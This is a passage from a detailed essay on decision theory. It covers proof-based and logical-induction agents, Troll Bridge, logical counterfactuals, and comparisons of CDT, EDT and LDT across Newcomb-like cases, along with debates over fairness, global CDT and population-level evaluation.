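The guarantee also doesn't extend to predictors that act on proofs about the agent. Suppose one predictor pays if PA proves that the agent raises its hand, and another pays if PA proves that it doesn't. A program that always raises its hand wins the first payment, and one that never does wins the second, but no agent of this kind, whose action depends on what is provable, can win both. If PA were inconsistent, everything would be provable, and the agent would do the same thing in both problems. A proof that it acts differently in the two would therefore prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't do.

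### Working out the forecast first

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which having more computing power seems to hurt the agent. The agent can work out the predictor's forecast before choosing, so it treats the contents of box B as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor has less computing power, but it can still foresee that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty.

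*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise using PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves is true. The predictor fills box B only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent uses proof-based UDT and considers the $1,001,000 outcome first.

| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | Proofs in ZFC up to a certain length | One-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
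| Proofs in ZFC up to a certain length | All proofs in PA | Two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that the predictor's proofs are reliable. The agent's search is finite, so PA can prove how the search runs and what the agent does. The agent can therefore prove that the box is full exactly when it one-boxes.

When the agent uses PA, it can instead trace the predictor's finite search and prove whether the box is full. If the box is full, the agent can prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the highest payoff it can prove is $1,000, from two-boxing. It therefore two-boxes either way. This has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

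A commenter pointed out that PA can't prove the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent can't be sure the prediction is reliable, and two-boxing may be right. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves one-boxing would yield nothing and doesn't prove it would yield $1,000,000. A program that one-boxed without calculating anything would have received the $1,000,000.

Working out the forecast is like seeing into the transparent box. An FDT agent that sees into the box gives up the extra $1,000 because it doesn't treat what it sees as fixed. To do the same after working out the forecast, it would have to avoid treating what it has calculated as fixed.

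### Conditioning and experiments

An agent that can't prove what its actions lead to might use probabilities instead. Logical induction, which Demski cited in defence of FDT, gets its probabilities from a simulated market in which traders bet on mathematical claims. The agent can then take the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it, much as an EDT agent would.

The $5 and $10 problem returns in this setting. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* imagines a trader that starts with most of the market's money and bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The bets are void unless the agent takes the $10. The market's prediction leads the agent to take the $5 instead, so the trader loses nothing, and this can go on forever. A commenter replied that the market would get this case right if it satisfied basic logical rules and gave probability 1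 to whatever someone had already proved. That doesn't help when the agent can't prove the payoffs, which is when it needs logical induction.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means occasionally acting at random. The bets then sometimes count, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly always. But random acts can be dangerous, and they are poor evidence about what happens when a predictor can foresee an act. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee thefts that are rare and random, so those thefts can be profitable, but would know if the applicant stole routinely.

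The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. Neither knows when the agent will explore, so the prediction doesn't change when the agent explores. In the rounds where it explores, taking both boxes always pays more, so the agent learns to two-box and misses the large prize.

In ordinary cases, UDT deals with such problems by choosing a policy from the agent's prior. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* argues that a logical inductor has no suitable prior to go back to. Suppose an agent has calculated a digit, 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor doesn't know. The agent gets a large reward if the digit is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would have made a small sacrifice had the digit been 0. This is like Nesov's game with Omega, except that a calculation replaces the coin. The agent would have no reason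 to make the sacrifice after seeing a 0, so it misses the reward when the digit is 1.

Some learning agents do one-box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests infra-Bayesian agents, which consider a set of probability distributions and prepare for the worst of them. The transparent box contains $1, and one-boxing is optimal if the predictor is more than 55% accurate, which is the threshold when the opaque box can contain $10. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the optimal action. But the experimenters gave it full information about the rewards and a world model designed for Newcomb-like problems, so the result doesn't show how an agent could discover that the forecast depends on its policy.

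### Troll Bridge

The rule against proving one's own action also has a drawback. In *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route. Crossing safely is worth 10 and the other route is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge, and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, crossing counts as dumb if PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove.

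PA is consistent, so crossing would be safe. But the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent would cross only if PA had also proved a better payoff for crossing.
3. PA would then have proved two different payoffs for something the agent does, so PA would be inconsistent.
4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and crossing would indeed lead to −10.
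5. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, it does. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

The agent doesn't cross. This may be reasonable, since it can't prove that PA is consistent. But it is strangely certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In a version with probabilities, the agent is clearly making a mistake. It crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, which is a form of playing chicken, and the troll blows up the bridge if it crosses for that reason. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it doesn't weigh a small risk against a gain of 10. It refuses to cross even if the explosion would lose it only 0.000001. An agent using logical induction might cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop.

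One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. The reply was that you can't assess a chess move by assuming you would have to be insane to make it, because you might then reject a good move only because you expected to reject it. This objection seems right, and it also applies to the agent who takes the $5.

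*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents an earlier version of the problem and identifies the faulty step. The proof goes backwards from the agent's crossing to the proof search that caused it, and then forwards to the explosion. An intervention in a causal graph would cut the link from the search to the act, but there is no good equivalent for proofs. The example responded to the hope that real consequences have shorter proofs than spurious ones. In one version, the wrong consequence has a short proof and any proof of the right one is much longer.

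The chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs but leaves them vulnerable to the troll. *Troll Bridge* acknowledges that the problem may be too hard to solve, and that we may have to accept some vulnerability to this kind of reasoning.

### Doing without logical counterfactuals

One way to avoid asking what would happen if a known program returned something it doesn't is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before choosing, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can work out what follows from each option and act on that. Proof-based UDT fits this view. But for an observer who already knows which action the program takes, every conditional about the other actions is trivially true, so the observer can't use them to judge the agent's choice. Spurious proofs and Troll Bridge also remain problems.

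The other way is to let the code vary. Suppose a robot reads its own code, goes left and asks what would have happened if it had gone right. On this view, it would have had different code and read something different, perhaps because its programmers wrote another program. This scenario contains no contradiction. A proof that the robot's actual code goes left no longer makes going right look bad, so the robot doesn't need to play chicken. This approach resembles Kocurek's variable reading of "my decision function", and it also needs a rule about how far back the differences go.

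Letting the robot's code vary also risks changing too much. Suppose going left has always paid the robot $10 and going right pays $5. A robot that went right despite this experience would probably come from a very different world, where going right might usually pay $100. If the actual robot relied on that payoff, it would go right and get $5. A defender can reply that it is even stranger to suppose that unchanged code, written to maximise money, would choose the smaller amount. But to choose well, the robot needs a branch where going right still pays $5, and letting its code vary doesn't guarantee one.

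## Comparing the decision rules across the cases

The table shows what each decision rule recommends to a selfish agent. It represents LDT by an agent who judges policies using her prior probabilities. Each CDT and LDT entry gives the choice, then what the theory holds fixed when comparing the options.

| Case | CDT | EDT | LDT | CDT's branch conflicts with | LDT's branch conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
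| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes; contents | One box | One box; predictor's accuracy | Predictor's reliability | Nothing further |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke; lesion | Refrain, unless a craving already reveals the lesion | Smoke; lesion | Nothing | Nothing further |
| Exact twin | Defect; twin's act | Cooperate | Cooperate; match between twins | The twins' being exact copies | Nothing further |
| Death in Damascus | No stable choice; Death's location | Stay | Stay; Death's accuracy | Death's reliability | Nothing further |
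| The same, with a $1 coin | Refuse the coin; Death's location | Buy it | Buy it; Death's accuracy | Death's reliability | Nothing further |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes; contents | Both boxes | One box; predictor's accuracy | Predictor's reliability | The full box |
| Hitchhiker, in the city | Keep the money; the rescue | Keep the money | Pay; driver's accuracy | Driver's reliability | Being in the city |
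| Omega's coin, after tails | Refuse; the toss | Refuse | Pay; the odds of the toss | Omega's reliability | The coin's landing tails |
| Bomb, if the simulated agent saw a bomb | Right; the bomb | Right | Left; predictor's accuracy | Predictor's reliability | The bomb |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse; termites and letter | Pay | Refuse; the odds of termites | Predictor's reliability | The letter |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pay; the threat | Pay | Refuse; blackmailer's accuracy | Blackmailer's reliability | The letter |
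| Bet on deterministic laws | Deny the laws she believes in; the past | Endorse them | Endorse them; past and laws | The laws | Nothing further |

In every row, an EDT agent holds fixed what she has observed and lets everything else vary with her act as far as she thinks the two are correlated. Her branches contradict nothing she believes, because conditioning only selects among possibilities she already allows. The last column leaves out conflicts with mathematics. LDT's branch has such a conflict in every row, unless it is the branch for the output that the LDT agent's function really has. If a predictor is fallible, CDT's branch is unlikely rather than impossible.

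LDT recommends the same act as EDT when something models or copies the agent's decision and she hasn't seen the result. It recommends the same act as CDT in the cases with the lesion and the termites, which are correlated with her act but don't depend on her decision function. It differs from both when she has already seen what the predictor did, or how Omega's coin landed, because CDT and EDT agents both take that observation as given when they compare their options.

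So a theory isn't the best one just because its hypotheticals contain the fewest impossibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that both CDT and FDT use hypotheticals that contain impossibilities. EDT's contain the fewest, but it pays the $1,000 demanded in the termite letter even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

### What a fatal option changes

Bomb and mechanical blackmail have nearly the same structure, as the comparison with ransomware suggested. Making the loss fatal lowers the error rate at which refusing to pay stops being the better policy. If the agent values her life at $1,000,000, Left is better in Bomb only if the predictor errs less than about once in 10,000 times. If a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb, the threshold is one in 11.

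Intuitions change much more than this, and not always in the same direction. The threat of death makes LDT's choice seem wise in the hitchhiker case and mad in Bomb, and it makes CDT seem foolish for turning down a $1 coin. People seem to favour whichever choice avoids death from the point where the story starts. The hitchhiker's story starts before the driver has decided whether to help, while Bomb starts after the predictor has died, when the agent is already in the one case in a trillion trillion where her policy fails. If Bomb started before the prediction and the agent had to choose a policy, Left would probably seem much less strange, since people accept far larger risks of death to save $100.

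### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers leave Newcomb's problem with about $990,000 on average, and CDT agents with about $11,000. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis gives the causal reply that there was no million for the two-boxers to take when they chose, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational". He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

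Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must at least agree that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich. He concludes, with regret, that followers of EDT needn't agree. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave $1,000,000 for anyone she expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. If EDT condemned one-boxing, then one-boxing would be excellent evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it. The same reasoning applies if EDT condemned two-boxing. If EDT condemned neither, the predictor would never leave the million, and EDT would favour two-boxing for the extra $1,000. The announcement therefore leads to a contradiction in every case. EDT's followers can consistently treat foreseeable riches as a mark of rationality, while CDT's followers can consistently deny that they are, and Lewis calls the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (Bales 2018) also argues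 that the appeal to riches doesn't settle the matter.

The causal reply is persuasive when the rewards have nothing to do with the choice. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu and people who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The better-fed guests haven't shown that their theory is right, because the two groups faced different choices. Neal makes a similar point about the smoking lesion. A healthy non-smoker might ask a dying smoker, "If you're so smart, why are you dying?" The smoker can answer that he has the lesion through no fault of his own.

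Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, therefore looks for a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and the theories still disagree. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying changes nothing inside. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay and sets a light:

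- If the box contains the cheque and the forecast is that she won't pay, the light is on.
- If it contains the invoice and the forecast is that she will pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, a second coin toss decides.

She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect. When the light is on, paying for the box guarantees that it contains the cheque, so EDT values paying at $3,000 and taking the box for free at about $2,667. When the light is off, EDT values paying at about −$3,667 and taking it for free at −$4,000. An EDT agent who looks therefore pays $3,000 whatever she sees. She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

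The case is a serious objection to EDT, but not to LDT. The output of an LDT agent's function affects the light but not the first coin, so she also takes the box for free and gains $1,000. She can dispute Wells's claim that opportunities are unequal in Newcomb's problem. Wells treats everything an agent can't causally affect as part of her circumstances, including the contents of box B. By LDT's standards, everyone receives the same offer, and the predictor fills the box for anyone whose function outputs one-boxing.

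*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* challenges the causal reply differently, using cases named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a Frankfurt case, an agent acts without interference, but a hidden observer would have forced her to act the same way if she had been about to do anything else. The paper argues that anyone who thinks this agent lacked the opportunity to act otherwise can't defend two-boxers by saying that they never had the opportunity to make more money.

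### Fair problems

No decision theory does best in every problem, because someone can always reward people for following a bad one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do well if a predictor paid them for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason.

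They also describe a game that shows how hard it is to define fairness. Each player presses one of two buttons and is fined $1,000 if a copy of an FDT agent presses the same one. The FDT agent presses the same button as her copy, so she pays. A CDT agent who knows what the copy will do presses the other button and pays nothing. The game meets the informal definition of fairness because the fine depends only on behaviour, yet it is plainly rigged against the FDT agent.

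Yudkowsky and Soares think the proper comparison is with a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they don't know how to convert every unfair problem into a matching one for another theory, or whether a match always exists.

MacAskill replies that a theory gains little support from doing best in a class of problems nobody can define. He adds that the appeal to classic cases assumes what it should prove, since causal theorists think two-boxing is the act with the higher expected utility. The restriction to fair problems is a good answer to cases where a predictor rewards silly theories. But FDT's defenders can't use it as evidence for FDT without a definition of fairness that doesn't just pick out the problems where FDT does best.

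### Acts, procedures and characters

MacAskill thinks the argument about riches fails to distinguish between several things that a theory might judge. The standard for which acts are right can differ from the best procedure for making decisions, and both can differ from the best character to have. In chess, for example, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do badly. She needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

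MacAskill argues that if FDT is a theory of the best decision procedure, it isn't a rival to CDT and EDT, which evaluate acts. He adds that FDT wouldn't always be the best procedure, because which procedure is best depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that you should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that if people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope she followed anything else. He is glad to use simple heuristics in ordinary life, since nobody could carry out any of these theories' calculations at every moment.

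MacAskill's alternative is global CDT, which applies CDT to everything we might evaluate. The right act, character or procedure is the one with the best expected effects. Global CDT can therefore approve both of defecting in a prisoner's dilemma and of being the kind of person who cooperates. He doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and the act it leads to is irrational, so no single thing is both.

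Abram Demski replied that FDT can also be read as a global theory, one that evaluates the output of an algorithm for a given input. If changing this output also changes what a predictor running the same algorithm does, global CDT should rate Left as the best output in Bomb, but it would still rate taking Left as the wrong act. Someone standing in front of the boxes can't follow both verdicts, and MacAskill and Demski disagree mainly about this conflict. MacAskill accepts that the verdicts can differ, but Demski thinks they should agree, so that the best procedures follow the best policies and the best policies choose the best acts.

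### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Demski also thinks that a good theory should endorse its own use, which CDT often fails to do. As with binding commitments, a CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem gains if she rewrites herself as a one-boxer before the predictor examines her. Her expected payoff rises from about $11,000 to $990,000, so she should pay up to $979,000 for the change. Her reason is entirely causal, since the new rule will influence the prediction.

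Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT endorses itself in fair problems, although the asymmetric games described earlier cast doubt on this for the version in their 2017 paper. Even if they are right, endorsing itself can't be enough to make a theory correct, because a rule that forbade its followers from ever changing rules would also endorse itself, however badly it handled everything else. A causal theorist can also deny that a correct theory must endorse itself, as Parfit did when he argued that a true theory may imply that we should believe a false one.

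### Imposing a theory on a whole population

Sjölander tries to replace vague claims about which theory "does better" with an explicit measure. The framework uses structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random term. An agent is one complete set of values for the random terms. One variable represents the decision theory she follows, and another represents her beliefs about the world. Pearl's interventions determine what would happen if she acted differently.

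As in the earlier comparison of CDT and EDT, a theory's performance is the average utility that would result if everyone in the population followed it. In MacAskill's terms, this is a way to evaluate decision procedures rather than acts.

Sjölander interprets CDT as choosing the act that would be best on average if everyone in the population did it. "Personal decision theory" (PDT) instead tells each agent to choose the act that would be best for her. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% not smoking. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and 60% get the better result for them, whereas everyone does if they all follow PDT.

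Sjölander proves that no theory performs better than PDT under two assumptions:

- The beliefs that agents need in order to apply their theory are correct.
- The choice of theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to.

Under the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that prescribes the same act for everyone, including EDT. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a PDT agent with correct beliefs knows exactly how each act would turn out for her, and with that knowledge it would be hard to do badly.

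Newcomb's problem violates the assumption about acts, since the predictor may respond to the theory itself. The average payoff is $1,000 times the share of people who two-box, plus $1,000,000 times the share whom the predictor expects to one-box. PDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. If the predictor would expect two-boxing from 99% of CDT or PDT agents and from 1% of EDT agents, the averages are:

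- CDT or PDT: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000
- EDT: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

But if half the boxes would be full whichever theory people followed, CDT and PDT average $501,000 and EDT averages $500,000. Sjölander also assumes that theories recommending the same act lead to the same forecasts, so if FDT recommends one-boxing, it performs exactly as EDT does.

A theory that randomises sometimes does best. Suppose the predictor runs two independent simulations and expects two-boxing only if both simulations two-box. An agent who two-boxes with probability *p* averages $1,000 × *p* + $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*²). This average is highest when *p* is 0.0005, where she gets 25 cents more than by always taking one box.

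The framework assumes that people act independently, so it leaves out problems where adopting a theory together might matter most. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one in which voting costs $1,000, and an agent receives $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. If all ten are CDT agents who know one another's theory, each will stay home unless she already expects the other nine to vote. Ten FDT agents will vote, because each reasons that the others will reach the same conclusion she does.

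### An experiment with learning agents

In a small practical test, the infra-Bayesian agent chose optimally in Newcomb's problem. It chose a probability of one-boxing, and the predictor read this probability before making a forecast. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. With a 90% accurate predictor, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2.

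*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* varies the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 100% and averages the results over 1,000 episodes. It describes what CDT and EDT agents would do but doesn't run any. EDT would make the same choices here as the infra-Bayesian agent, so the experiment can't distinguish EDT from LDT. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution about the worst case doesn't explain its success either, because the agent already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

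That caution matters in another of their experiments, which has no predictor. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and in risky worlds the lever that rewards the agent more often sometimes subtracts 1,000 from its total. When 99% of worlds are risky, the cautious agent typically falls 9.6 short of the best possible total, while an ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly thinks only 1% are risky falls about 610 short. When only 1% are risky and the Bayesian agent knows it, the cautious agent falls 39.6 short and the Bayesian agent 0.4. Which agent does better depends on the world it is in, as MacAskill argued about decision procedures.
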